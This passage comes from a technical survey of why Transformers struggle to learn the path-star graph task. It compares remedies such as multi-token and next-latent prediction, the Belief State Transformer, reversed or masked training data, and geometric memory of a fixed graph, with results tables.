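Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried teacherless training on adding two numbers of up to three digits. They padded the numbers with zeros to three digits and the answers to four. They trained a small Transformer on random samples from the million possible sums, excluding a test set. It learned fastest with the answer reversed, slightly more slowly with the dummy tokens of teacherless training, and slowest with ordinary next-token training.

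The order fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's suspicion that the leading digits act as hints. Dummy tokens in the input remove these hints, so the network can start with the last digit, which needs no carry, and then move left to the harder digits.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the correct earlier tokens in the input. In the version that Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, the network has $k$ output heads, which are small modules that turn its internal vectors into predictions. At each position, one head predicts the next token, another the token after that, and so on. The loss averages over the heads:

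$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_{\theta,j}(r_{i+j-1} \mid x, r_{<i})$$

With $k = 1$, this is the ordinary next-token loss. With $k = 2$, the network has to predict both 7 and 31 after reading the start node 12. The extra head cannot follow the edge from 7 because 7 is not yet in its input.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* trained Transformers this way, then generated answers with the next-token head alone, one token at a time. Unlike teacherless training, this leaves generation unchanged. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, a 16-million-parameter network trained on half a million examples with $k = 2$ solved every test graph. The same network with $k = 1$ stayed at 50 per cent however many examples it received. The results are averages over three runs.

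One additional token is enough for a path of five nodes, probably because the extra head receives targets at different distances from the goal. When the input ends with the first node, the extra target is the node just before the goal, one lookup back. When the input ends with the start, the extra target is two lookups back. The first node is three lookups back. The network can therefore learn the chain one step at a time, as in teacherless training.

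Frydenlund's 2025 paper on the path-star task explores a related objective, which ranks future tokens instead of predicting each with its own head. In the example, a network that has read 12 should score 7 highest, then 31, then 58, and all other labels lower. A single list of scores can express this order, so a ranking loss does not in principle need additional heads. The loss also makes 31 and 58 targets before the input contains 7.

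### Tasks without the cheat

Multi-token prediction might help only because it makes the Clever Hans cheat less useful. To test this, the team used a binary tree with five nodes, in which the path can branch at every step, so the correct earlier nodes don't determine the next one. Models trained on next-token prediction learned this task, and their accuracy rose with more data and larger networks. Multi-token training was still better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network. The team concludes that multi-token prediction has benefits beyond removing the cheat.

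The tree also differs from the path-star graph in a second way that helps next-token training. After the first correct choice, the network faces another choice closer to the goal, which requires a shorter lookahead. These later choices are easier versions of the first, and they keep contributing to the loss because no simple rule predicts them. The tree therefore both removes the cheat and adds subtask decomposition. High scores on it are also limited evidence, because the team warns that with half a million examples, a large network might memorise all the possible problems.

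The two other tasks were the number puzzle Countdown and 3-SAT, a form of the satisfiability problem. The 3-SAT formulas had seven variables and 45 clauses, and a solution had to satisfy every clause. The table gives the percentage of problems solved for each number of tokens predicted at once.

| Tokens predicted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 62.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
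| 3-SAT | 10.4 | 28.2 | 69.5 | 63.1 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 87.5 |

The gain on 3-SAT is large, though not perfectly steady. An assignment has only seven values, so seven heads can predict all of it from one position. On Countdown, predicting a second token made almost no difference, and predicting seven added less than five percentage points. The team reported the final score for 3-SAT but the best score reached during training for Countdown, which tends to overstate every method's performance.

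*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports a larger gain on a different version of Countdown, with half a million training problems and target numbers in the test that were not used in training. Multi-token prediction with eight additional tokens raised accuracy from 33.1 to 57.3 per cent. Most of the arithmetic errors were in the last equation. After a bad start, a network would often write a false final equation that appeared to reach the target.

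### How an extra target can teach backward search

*How Transformers Learn to Plan* also gives a proof for a simplified Transformer with two attention layers, which learns graphs with two three-node paths only when it is trained to predict two tokens at once. For example, if the paths are 12 → 7 → 58 and 12 → 44 → 23 and the goal is 58, the prompt lists the four edges as pairs, then the goal, then the start. The table shows the tokens and what the first layer copies to each position in the solution.

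| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 12 | 7 | 44 | 23 | 7 | 58 | 12 | 44 | 58 | 12 |
| Copied by layer 1 | – | 12 | 7 | 44 | 23 | 7 | 58 | 12 | 44 | 58 |

The first layer copies the token from the previous position. This brings the goal, 58, to the last position and brings 7 to position 6, where 58 appears as the end of an edge. The second layer uses the copied 58 to locate the 58 at position 6, then reads the 7 stored there and outputs it. Position 9 also contains the goal but is not part of an edge, so the layer learns a penalty for that position. The network has gone one step back from the goal, and the team calls this a reverse-reasoning circuit.

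Next-token training does not find this circuit. At the start, the second layer gives all ten positions equal weight, so the output is an average of everything the first layer has copied. To make 7 more likely, the first layer should copy from positions where the correct middle node might be. For the last position, the previous token is always the goal, never the middle node. The first gradient step therefore reduces attention to the previous position, which the circuit needs, and increases attention to more distant ones. By the proof's figures, the gradient away from the previous position is about twice as strong as the gradient towards each of the others.

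With $k = 2$, the extra target after 12 is the goal, and the goal is always in the previous position. Predicting it is trivial because the prompt contains it, but learning to do so trains the first layer to copy from the previous position. In the analysed network, the extra head reads the first layer directly, so its gradient does not pass through the untrained second layer. The team calls this gradient decoupling. Once the first layer copies correctly, the loss on 7 can train the second layer to match 58 with its occurrence in the edge list.

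The proof treats these as two separate phases and holds the first layer fixed during the second. For next-token training, it establishes the direction of the gradient only at the start. The circuit is also incomplete. If the last token in the input is 7 instead of 12, the first layer still copies 58 and the network outputs 7 again, although the correct next node is 58. More importantly, the heads in the trained multi-token models share the whole network below them, so their gradients pass through its upper layers, and strict gradient decoupling holds only in the simplified model.

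Some evidence suggests that larger networks find a similar solution. The team trained a standard eight-layer Transformer on a million graphs with five paths of five nodes. After next-token training, it solved 97 per cent of the training graphs but only 20 per cent of the test graphs, and it attended mainly to the start when choosing the first node. When trained to predict three tokens at once, it solved all the graphs and attended strongly to the goal in its third and fourth layers. This attention pattern is consistent with backward search, but it does not show that the model learned backward search from the extra prediction heads through the mechanism in the proof.

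### The Belief State Transformer

A network can predict several future tokens without representing how they depend on each other. Suppose the next two tokens are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Two separate heads can each correctly give 0 and 1 a probability of one half, but they would make the same predictions if the tokens were independent. *The Belief State Transformer* proposes an objective that requires the network to form a belief state, which is a vector with enough information about the past to sample the entire future with the correct probabilities.

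The method trains two encoders, one that reads the beginning of a sequence from left to right and one that reads the ending from right to left. The network uses their two vectors to predict the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. If the beginning stops at 12 and the ending consists of 58, the targets are 7 and 31. Training uses all pairs of beginnings and endings, including pairs with an empty ending, where the network must predict the last token from the beginning alone.

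A network that performs both tasks perfectly can generate the future backwards. It samples the last token, adds it to the ending, samples the token before it, and continues until it reaches the beginning. The vector for the beginning doesn't change during this process, so it must already be a belief state, meaning that it contains everything relevant about the past. The paper proves that neither perfect next-token prediction nor multi-token prediction with separate heads guarantees such a vector. An ordinary Transformer can leave information in earlier positions and retrieve it by attention when needed.

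The Belief State Transformer solved all three path-star shapes in the paper: two paths of five nodes, five paths of five nodes and two paths of twenty nodes. Next-token training stayed at chance, as did a version that sometimes replaced the goal with a node halfway along the path. Removing either the previous-token loss or the backward encoder reduced the Belief State Transformer's accuracy to chance.

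The success thus required a change to the network as well as the loss, so it is weaker evidence about the objective than GPT-2 Large's recovery under teacherless training. But the backward encoder adds no information during generation, because it receives an empty ending and its output is a constant that the program can compute in advance. The forward encoder, an ordinary Transformer, has to find the first node from the prompt, so the backward encoder helps by changing what the forward encoder learns during training.

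The team then trained small networks to recover future tokens from the forward encoder's vector at the start of the answer. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, the networks recovered every later node from this vector, but only incomplete information from the vector produced by next-token training. Information about the end of the path also appeared earlier in training than information about its beginning. GPT-2 Large had learned the nodes in the same order under teacherless training, which suggests that both methods teach the backward solution. The extra predictions also keep the task from becoming as hard as parity.

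These experiments used new graphs throughout training and only 50 labels. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers* reports that with the original 200,000 fixed examples and 100 labels, the Belief State Transformer still solved graphs with five paths of five nodes but began to fail on graphs with seven paths of seven nodes.

### Predicting the network's next state

Ahn, Lamb and Langford proposed joint multi-token prediction in 2025 as a way to obtain a belief state with less computation. The method predicts future tokens together instead of separately, and adds a small module that forces information about the past through a single compact vector. It guarantees a belief state only if it predicts enough future tokens to reveal the underlying state.

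Next-latent prediction adds a small helper network that predicts the main network's next internal vector. If $h_t$ is the final vector at token $t$, the helper $g$ computes

$$\hat{h}_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

from that vector and the correct next token. The loss adds to the next-token loss the distance between $\hat{h}_{t+1}$ and the actual vector $h_{t+1}$, as well as a penalty if the two vectors lead to different token probabilities. The helper can also apply its rule repeatedly to predict several vectors ahead. Developers can discard it after training, and the main network then generates text as usual.

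Teacher forcing still applies, so the helper receives the correct 7 after 12, but unlike the main network it can't access the graph directly. To predict the vector at 7, which should indicate that 31 comes next, it needs the vector at 12 to contain information about the rest of the path. The additional loss therefore rewards the main network for computing the path before the first choice. Storing only the path to the goal takes less room than storing the whole graph.

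With the original 200,000 examples, Transformers trained this way solved close to 100 per cent of graphs with two paths of ten nodes, five paths of five nodes and seven paths of seven nodes. Multi-token prediction and its joint version each failed on at least one of these shapes, even though their targets extended to the goal. The smaller dataset may partly explain this, because multi-token prediction had solved five paths of five nodes with a million examples.

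The same team trained Mamba with next-latent prediction on graphs with five paths of five nodes and found that it solved a significantly larger share of them. Mamba's failure on this graph is therefore at least partly a failure of learning, since changing the objective improved its performance while its own layers stayed the same. Teacherless training had not provided this evidence. However, next-latent prediction adds a helper to the network during training, and the result covers only one graph shape.

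Another experiment shows that the new objective cannot remove the limit on networks of fixed depth. The team trained two-layer Transformers on 12-token sequences to track rearrangements of five elements, like the five balls in the proofs about fixed depth. Next-latent prediction improved accuracy on sequences of up to 12 tokens, but both it and next-token training failed on sequences of 36 tokens. The helper network succeeded on more than 95 per cent of the longer sequences when it ran without the Transformer after the first token. The fixed-depth limit does not apply to the helper network because it makes a nonlinear update at every token.

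The team also trained networks on random routes through Manhattan. In the ordinary test, every network always chose a legal next turn. The researchers then replaced three quarters of the turns with random legal detours. The network trained on next-token prediction completed 85 per cent of trips, while those trained on multi-token and next-latent prediction each completed 95 per cent. The networks therefore differed in how well they could recover from an unexpected position, despite their high next-token accuracy in the ordinary test.

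### Costs in training and next-token accuracy

Objectives that require predicting further ahead usually make next-token prediction worse. On short children's stories, the original Belief State Transformer had a next-token loss of 1.013, compared with 0.929 for an ordinary Transformer, and trained about fifteen times more slowly. A revised version uses the same parameters for both encoders, trains on 2 per cent of the pairs and gives ordinary next-token prediction most of the weight in the loss. It reached a next-token loss of 0.926 and was about four times slower than the ordinary Transformer. However, the path-star results come from the original version.

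The next table compares the methods in language models with about 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. The models in the perplexity column predicted one step further than usual. The Belief State Transformer has no perplexity score because full training was too expensive.

| Training method | Parameters in training | Steps per second, one extra step | Steps per second, eight extra steps | Perplexity |
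|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 1.32 billion | 3.09 | – | 10.52 |
| Multi-token | 1.37–1.72 billion | 2.80 | 1.70 | 10.90 |
| Joint multi-token | 1.34 billion | 3.15 | 2.02 | 11.08 |
| Next-latent | 1.40 billion | 3.09 | 1.73 | 10.83 |
| Belief State Transformer | 2.57 billion | 0.89 | – | – |

The Belief State Transformer has no such horizon, and the table lists its only speed under one extra step. Next-latent prediction with one step barely reduced speed, but even it increased perplexity. On multiple-choice tests of language understanding, predicting two vectors ahead with this method raised average accuracy from 58.8 to 59.2 per cent. Multi-token prediction did not improve it. The large gains on path-star graphs therefore did not carry over to general language tasks at this scale.

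### Latent lookahead

The methods above barely change the amount of computation during generation, but the method in *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) increases it. Before the network outputs a token, it feeds its final vector back in as an additional input several times. Training requires the first of these vectors to predict the next token, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. The vectors can attend to one another in both directions, so a prediction about a later token can change the prediction of an earlier one. The network then generates the next token from the first vector.

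In a Sudoku puzzle, for example, the first empty cell might allow either 1 or 3, but if a later cell can only be 3, the first must be 1. The team tested small two-layer Transformers on such puzzles, on mazes and on ProsQA, which asks which of two nodes a given node connects to. The comparison model in the middle column has the same number of pause tokens, which are blank inputs that let the network do more computation.

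| Task | Next-token | With pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| ProsQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

The maze result is weak because the gain over next-token training amounts to six of the 200 test mazes. The Sudoku gains are much larger, and a deeper network did not achieve them with next-token training. With 32 layers, it solved 80 per cent of the small puzzles.

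To separate the effect of the loss from that of the added computation, Noci and colleagues trained a version of latent lookahead that fed back the same number of vectors but gave only the last one a target. It did better than next-token training, so the extra computation helped by itself. Training every vector to predict its own future token helped further. Multi-token prediction without the extra computation also improved accuracy on Sudoku, but its gains levelled off as the number of predicted tokens grew. Restricting the vectors to the usual causal mask reduced accuracy. The method's gains therefore came from the objective, the additional passes and the altered mask together.

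The team also added latent lookahead to two pretrained language models, Olmo 2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion), while training them further on mathematics and logic. The results were mixed and, overall, no better than those of ordinary training. The pretrained models seemed to have difficulty learning to look ahead.

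## Experiments that keep next-token prediction and change the data

Teacherless and multi-token training let Transformers learn to predict the first node by changing the objective. Transformers can also learn to find paths with the ordinary next-token loss if the training examples are changed. The simplest change is to write the answer in reverse.

### Writing the path backwards

In the graph with the paths 12 → 7 → 31 → 58 and 12 → 44 → 90 → 23, the reversed answer for goal 58 is 58, 31, 7, 12. Finding each node after 58 takes one lookup and requires no choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained their three networks on reversed answers with the same loss, teacher forcing and number of examples as before. The table gives the percentage of new graphs that each network solved.

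| Graph | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 99.8 | 99.9 | 96.2 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 100 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With the paths reversed, GPT-2 Large solved even the largest graph. In the forward order, it had written only 3.5 per cent of the paths on that graph correctly and had not learned to follow edges at all, so the number of nodes alone cannot explain that failure. It is unclear why the network learned to follow edges backwards but not forwards, since both take one lookup per node.

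These results show that networks trained with next-token prediction can produce such paths, and that they fail only when an early token depends on later ones. But a network can solve the reversed task just by following edges, so the experiment cannot show whether next-token training can teach a network to look ahead. Frydenlund makes a similar point and regards the reversed path task as solved for the wrong reasons, whereas reversed addition seems more legitimate because people also start with the last digit.

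Reversal also requires the developer to know in advance which order will help. Most text has no obvious helpful order, and Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) found that language models predict text less well from right to left than from left to right.

### Adding easier versions of the task

In experiments from 2025, Frydenlund kept the forward order and looked for other changes that would make the task learnable. The eight-layer Transformers were small, with two attention heads per layer and vectors of length 64, and they trained on new graphs throughout. Success varied widely between runs, so Frydenlund ran almost every experiment with five random seeds. A run counted as successful if the network wrote more than 95 per cent of the test paths correctly.

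The set-up also differed from Bachmann and Nagarajan's in that the start and goal came before the graph, and there were only as many labels as nodes. Even so, all 40 runs on the unmodified task failed, on graphs with two to five paths of five or seven nodes. Because one cannot tune the learning rate on a task that no network learns, Frydenlund tuned the settings on an easier version.

In one successful change, Frydenlund hid some of the correct answer tokens during training by replacing random ones in the input with a mask token, a random node label or a mixture of the two. If a mask hides the 7, the network cannot find 31 by following an edge from 7. It has to go back one step from 58, which is also the first step in finding 7. This is a borderline case of keeping the objective, since the loss and targets stay the same but the inputs change. Hiding every answer token would amount to teacherless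 training. Frydenlund considers partial masking standard because developers have long added such noise to ordinary next-token training.

Another change was to train mostly on trees and test on path-star graphs. Suppose that node 7 leads to both 31 and 40, that 31 leads to 65, and that 40 leads to the goal, 58. The network has to write every node on this side of the graph, finishing one branch before it starts the next and ending with the goal:

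12, 7, 31, 65, 40, 58.

After 7, following an edge could lead to 31 or 40, so the cheat no longer determines the next token. The network has to write 31 because 40 leads to the goal and must come later. It can work this out with one lookup back from 58, but choosing 7 over 44 at the start takes two, so the fork is an easier version of the original decision. Frydenlund calls these graphs split trees and mixed them with ordinary path-star graphs, which made up a tenth of the training examples.

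The other two changes leave all the correct answer tokens visible. In one, the prompt names a random node on the path as the goal, but the network still has to write the whole path. If the prompt names 31 instead of 58, the network can find the first node with only one lookup. In the other, the training graphs have paths of different lengths.

The next table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded. The masking results are for runs in which mask tokens hid several consecutive answer tokens. For mixed lengths, the headings give the longest path. Path lengths in the test graphs varied in the same way, so those tests were somewhat easier.

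| Training data | 2 paths of 5 nodes | 5 of 5 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Masked answer tokens | 100 | 60 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Split trees | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| Random goal on the path | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | – | – |
| Mixed path lengths | 100 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

### Is the cheat the cause?

Frydenlund concludes that networks fail because the original task does not break the problem into subtasks. In the original data, the first node is the only target that requires a backward search, and predicting it always takes the whole chain of lookups. Each successful change adds targets that need only part of the chain.

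In a further experiment, Frydenlund varied the number of paths while keeping their length fixed at five nodes. This made the training data more diverse without adding shorter chains. No run succeeded, which suggests that variety alone is not enough.

Random goals and mixed lengths leave the Clever Hans cheat fully available, yet the network also learns the first node, so preventing the cheat is unnecessary. Networks that solve the task may well keep using the cheat. In some successful runs on the easier version that Frydenlund used for tuning, accuracy on the later nodes did not change when the network learned the first node, which suggests that it was still predicting those later nodes by following edges.

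Teacherless training removes the cheat, but it also makes predicting the later nodes an easier version of predicting the first, so its success does not show which effect matters. Frydenlund's experiments with random goals and mixed lengths provide these easier tasks without removing the cheat, and they succeed on small graphs.

This revises Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation more than it rejects it. In their account, too, the correct tokens in the input allow a cheat that makes the later answer tokens useless for learning the backward search. Frydenlund calls this adulteration of supervision. They disagree about what this implies for other tasks. If training data usually contain easier versions of a hard decision, next-token training can succeed despite the cheat, and the path-star failure is weak evidence about more complex tasks.

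Frydenlund also claims that decomposition is necessary, which is harder to defend. In the same paper, networks learned small graphs when the edges of each path appeared in order, although this ordering adds no easier versions of the task. Decomposition is also loosely defined. If a visible answer token comes before a masked one, the network may learn to take two steps forwards from the visible token instead of searching backwards from the goal. Frydenlund counts this as decomposition but acknowledges that subtasks of a different kind make a formal definition difficult. Without a formal definition, almost any change that works can easily be described as some kind of decomposition.

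A more specific hypothesis is that the task is hard because the answer is very sensitive to a single token. Changing the goal from 58 to 23 changes every later node in the answer, and Transformers have difficulty learning highly sensitive functions, with parity as the extreme case. If this were the main obstacle, naming several nodes on the path in the training prompts should help more than naming one, but it helped less. With three paths of seven nodes, 80 per cent of runs succeeded when the training prompts named one random goal, and none succeeded when they named a random selection of nodes. However, Frydenlund considers the test inconclusive because the selections may have added too much noise.

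### Conflicting results with intermediate goals

*The Belief State Transformer* had also used intermediate goals to test whether easier subtasks would help, but its Transformer still performed at chance.

To explain the conflict, Frydenlund repeated the random-goal experiment in conditions closer to Bachmann and Nagarajan's, using a fixed dataset of one million examples and 100 labels, and placing the start and goal after the graph. On graphs with five-node paths, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, compared with 16 of 20 under Frydenlund's usual conditions. At a success rate of 15 per cent, a researcher who tried five runs would have a 44 per cent chance of seeing them all fail.

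This shows how easily one could miss a positive result, but it does not fully resolve the conflict. The experiments in The Belief State Transformer also used new graphs throughout training, so overfitting to a fixed dataset cannot explain their result. Frydenlund also suggests that poorly chosen training settings may have caused the failure, and these are hard to improve until one finds a version of the task that networks can learn. Neither paper shows that the settings were the cause.

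### Following a path without having to choose one

To find out which part of the task is hard, Frydenlund trained networks to write a scratchpad, a sequence of intermediate results, before the answer. In the most informative version, the scratchpad paired the first node of each path with the node at its end. For the example graph it would be

7, 58, 44, 23.

The network had to list all the paths, so it did not have to decide which one led to the goal. It only had to sort the pairs numerically, by first node or by end node. Frydenlund tested both orders, with either member of the pair written first. After writing a correct scratchpad, the network could easily find the answer by looking up the goal in the list, finding its partner and following the edges from there. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task, and all 4 used graphs with two paths.

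The networks learned most of what the scratchpad required. They identified the first nodes, which are the neighbours of the start, and the end nodes, which have no outgoing edges, and they sorted whichever set they had to. But they could not match the first nodes to the end nodes. With four paths, they guessed the first partner correctly about a quarter of the time, the second a third, and the third half, as expected from choosing at random among those left.

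Given node 7, the network only had to follow the edges from there to 31 and then 58, without outputting 31. The path had no branches, and the network had no goal to track. Frydenlund concludes that the core difficulty is reconstructing the path, and doubts that the task counts as a planning problem.

This conclusion fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's formal argument better than their broader claims. That argument is about learning a chain of operations from its final result, and it applies whether the chain begins at the goal or at the first node. A failure to learn such a chain may well hinder planning, but it would also hinder tasks that require no choice between alternatives.

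Another scratchpad listed the nodes of the correct path in any order. Listing them backwards from the goal would have made the task easy, but the network did not learn to do this. It solved all the graphs with five-node paths. With nine-node paths, it succeeded in every run only when the graph had two paths, and it never succeeded when the graph had four or five. Frydenlund takes this as evidence that networks do not find the backward order unless training supplies it directly. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the training examples listed the nodes in random orders and the targets gave equal weight to every node not yet listed. A network that always predicted the next node in backward order would therefore have had a higher loss than one that spread its probability equally over those nodes.

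Some scratchpads can therefore create new shortcuts without teaching the missing operation. The networks that learned to sort the end nodes could do this without reconstructing a path, and sorting did not help them with the pairing.

### Larger graphs and other shapes

None of Frydenlund's changes to the data worked reliably on larger graphs. With split trees, the success rate for three paths fell from 100 per cent at seven nodes to zero at nine. Ranking future tokens, which changes the objective, did best on larger graphs, with three of five runs succeeding on two paths of fifteen nodes.

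Part of this decline may be due to the limit of 100 million training graphs. With four paths of seven nodes, only one of the five split-tree runs succeeded, but all five exceeded chance by more than ten percentage points. Frydenlund expects that such runs would have succeeded with more training.

The networks' eight layers may be another limit. Eight layers are enough to follow a seven-node path one lookup at a time, but longer paths may require the doubling method, and it is not known whether that method is harder to learn. Depth cannot be the whole explanation, because adding paths also lowered the success rate without lengthening the chain of lookups.

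According to Frydenlund, Saparov and colleagues (2025) found similar problems on graphs of other shapes in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. The team trained networks to find the shortest path in a graph given as a shuffled list of edges, and the shape of the training graphs strongly affected how well the networks generalised. The networks generalised best when trained on a "balanced distribution", in which every number of lookahead steps was equally common.

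Frydenlund uses this to explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks learned a task very similar to the one Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks failed to learn. Both tasks allowed the networks to predict some later nodes by following edges, but Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs included searches of every length, while Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star graphs included only one length.

Models trained on balanced graphs still struggled with larger graphs. Fewer than 20 per cent of runs succeeded on balanced graphs with more than about 40 nodes, even though the best models trained on 883 million examples. Scratchpads that wrote out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, did not remove this limit either.

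Most of these experiments used encoder-only Transformers, which have no causal mask. Therefore, neither a lack of short searches nor the causal constraint can explain all of the difficulty on large graphs. Frydenlund suggests that some of the difficulty may be specific to artificial graphs with meaningless labels, and warns against treating these graphs as a substitute for search problems in natural data.

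### Nagarajan's reply on wasted supervision

Nagarajan expects training on mixed path lengths to make the task learnable. According to the *FAQ*, a network can learn a chain of lookups only with some form of step-by-step supervision, which could come from easier examples, as in Sanford and colleagues' experiments, or from written intermediate steps.

The remaining criticism is that next-token training is inefficient. It wastes the supervision that the later nodes of the answer could provide, so the developer has to supply the same information in some other way.

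Frydenlund's analysis supports this point. With random goals or mixed lengths, each example contains only one target that teaches the backward search. Frydenlund compares this to training a language model on a single token from each text, and suggests that this may explain the methods' limited success. Masking and split trees can provide several useful targets in one answer.

The two positions are compatible on small graphs. Next-token training can learn the task if the data contain easier versions of it, and it can also waste information that another objective would use. The positions differ on how much this matters in practice. Frydenlund expects the effect to be small in complex tasks, where easier versions of a decision probably occur naturally, but sees more risk in training on symbolic reasoning problems in which each token follows directly from the one before.

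The experiments do not measure how large this waste is. Frydenlund's networks trained on up to 100 million graphs, while a much larger network trained with multi-token prediction solved graphs with two paths of five nodes after training on half a million. Because the networks differed in size, the objective alone may not explain the whole difference in the number of examples.

### Storing the graph in the weights

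All these changes help the network learn a chain of lookups. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a Transformer and a Mamba model to memorise one fixed path-star graph from examples of single edges and some complete paths. Both models found paths that had never appeared complete in training, without needing the chain of lookups.

The edge examples covered both directions, because a network that has only learned to go from 7 to 31 may be unable to go from 31 to 7. The team also added pause tokens before the answer.

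Guessing cannot explain the success. A graph of 50,000 nodes with ten edges per path would have about 5,000 paths, so a guess would be right only 0.02 per cent of the time.

The result is surprising because the path examples had none of the features that helped Frydenlund's networks. All the paths in a graph had the same length, and the test paths shared only the start node with the training paths. In one version, the first node was the only target in the path examples, so the later nodes could not have served as intermediate steps. The edge examples taught the network single lookups but not how to combine them.

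### A small example of geometric memory

One way to memorise a graph is as a lookup table. The network gives each node an arbitrary vector and stores the edges in a separate matrix. If $\Phi(u)$ is the vector for node $u$ and $W$ is that matrix, the score for going from $u$ to $v$ is

$$f(u,v) = \Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v)$$

This score is high only if an edge connects the two nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this associative memory. A network with such a memory would need one lookup for each step back from the end of a path to find the first node.

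In geometric memory, the vectors themselves contain the structure of the graph. In its simplest form, the score is the dot product of the two vectors:

$$f(u,v) = \Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)$$

For example, leave out the start node and consider the two remaining chains, 7–31–58 and 44–90–23. Suppose the network assigns them these vectors:

| Node | 7 | 31 | 58 | 44 | 90 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
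| First number | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

The score for 58 and its neighbour 31 is 0.59 × 0.84, or about 0.5. The score for 58 and 7 is 0.59 × 0.59, or about 0.35, although no edge connects them. The score for 58 and 44 is 0. To choose between the two possible first nodes, the network only has to compare 0.35 with 0. If the vectors were suitably arranged, a path of ten edges would need no more steps than this.

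These numbers come from the edges alone. A table can represent the graph, with a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and a 0 for every other pair. The table is a weighted sum of simple patterns, its eigenvectors. For the chain 7–31–58, the pattern with the largest positive weight, $\sqrt{2}$, assigns 0.5, 0.71 and 0.5 to the three nodes. It contributes $\sqrt{2} \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 0.35$ to the entry for 7 and 58. In the full table, a pattern with negative weight cancels this contribution, so the entry is zero. A network that keeps mainly the strongest positive patterns therefore stores each edge less precisely but gains information about which nodes are on the same path.

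### Evidence for the geometry in both architectures

In both trained architectures, the two ends of a path had similar vectors, even for paths absent from the path examples.

The pattern also emerged when the team trained the networks only on single edges, so the networks had not learned it from examples of path-finding. It was even stronger in Mamba than in the Transformer. After further training on first nodes alone, these networks found the first nodes of unseen paths with high accuracy.

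In another test, the team froze the vectors so that the networks could not learn useful ones. The networks could then no longer learn the path task, which makes it more likely that the geometry causes the success instead of merely accompanying it.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found similar arrangements in a simple three-layer network with neither attention nor a recurrent state, but only on small graphs. Forming a geometric memory therefore does not seem to depend on a feature that distinguishes Transformers from Mamba.

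It is unclear why networks learn the geometry rather than a lookup table. Limited capacity is probably not the reason. Earlier theory suggests that a network with vectors of about the length used here, 400, can store roughly 160,000 associations in a lookup table, and a path-star graph with 50,000 nodes has only 49,999 edges. Learning speed doesn't explain it either, because on small graphs the lookup table formed in two training steps and the geometry took about a hundred. The geometry is also not much more compact than the table for sparse graphs such as these. The team found that a simpler, two-layer network tends towards the strongest patterns, but did not explain why deeper networks learn the geometry instead of the table.

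### Why the hardness argument does not apply

Bachmann and Nagarajan's Proposition 3 assumes that the network must search for a whole chain of lookups, which takes exponentially longer as the path grows. With geometric memory, the network can make a single comparison instead. The proposition remains valid, but its assumption does not hold in this case.

In the original task, node 58 belongs to a different path in every example, so its stored vector cannot contain information about the path. The network has to work out the connections from each prompt. When the graph is fixed, training can build this information into the vectors over many updates, and the finished network only has to use it.

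Earlier hardness results also do not settle the matter, for a mathematical reason. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, such results typically show that some function in a large class is hard to learn, not that a particular one is. Recent work by Abbe and colleagues and by Shoshani and Shamir shows that gradient descent has difficulty learning a single fixed function, parity over all the bits. Through the reduction from parity to path-star graphs, this strengthens the case that the original task is hard. As far as Noroozizadeh and colleagues report, no one has established a similar connection for a graph stored in the weights.

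Success still depends on what the training examples contain. On the large graphs, the edge examples had to include both directions. Noroozizadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained only on paths through graphs of fewer than 500 nodes could reproduce paths and parts of paths they had seen, but could not find new ones. They suspect those networks failed because they had not memorised the edges separately. Their own positive results are limited to path-star graphs and related trees, and they note that studies of whether pretrained language models can answer questions that combine two stored facts have had mixed results.

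## Experiments in which the architecture changes the result

Most of the experiments that made the path-star task learnable changed the objective or the data and kept the network the same. In 2024, Frydenlund instead varied the network, training four kinds of Transformer on the same shuffled graphs. They differ in which positions the causal mask restricts.

### Transformers without a causal mask

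A decoder-only Transformer applies the causal mask to both the prompt and the answer. An encoder–decoder encodes the prompt without a mask, so every edge in the prompt can attend to every other, and then generates the answer with a separate, masked decoder. Frydenlund trained both to predict the next token under teacher forcing.

The other two kinds have no causal mask. Frydenlund trained them to predict a random selection of hidden answer tokens from the prompt and the remaining answer tokens. An encoder–encoder processes the prompt and the answer in separate encoders. An encoder-only Transformer processes them together, so positions in the graph can also attend to positions in the answer.

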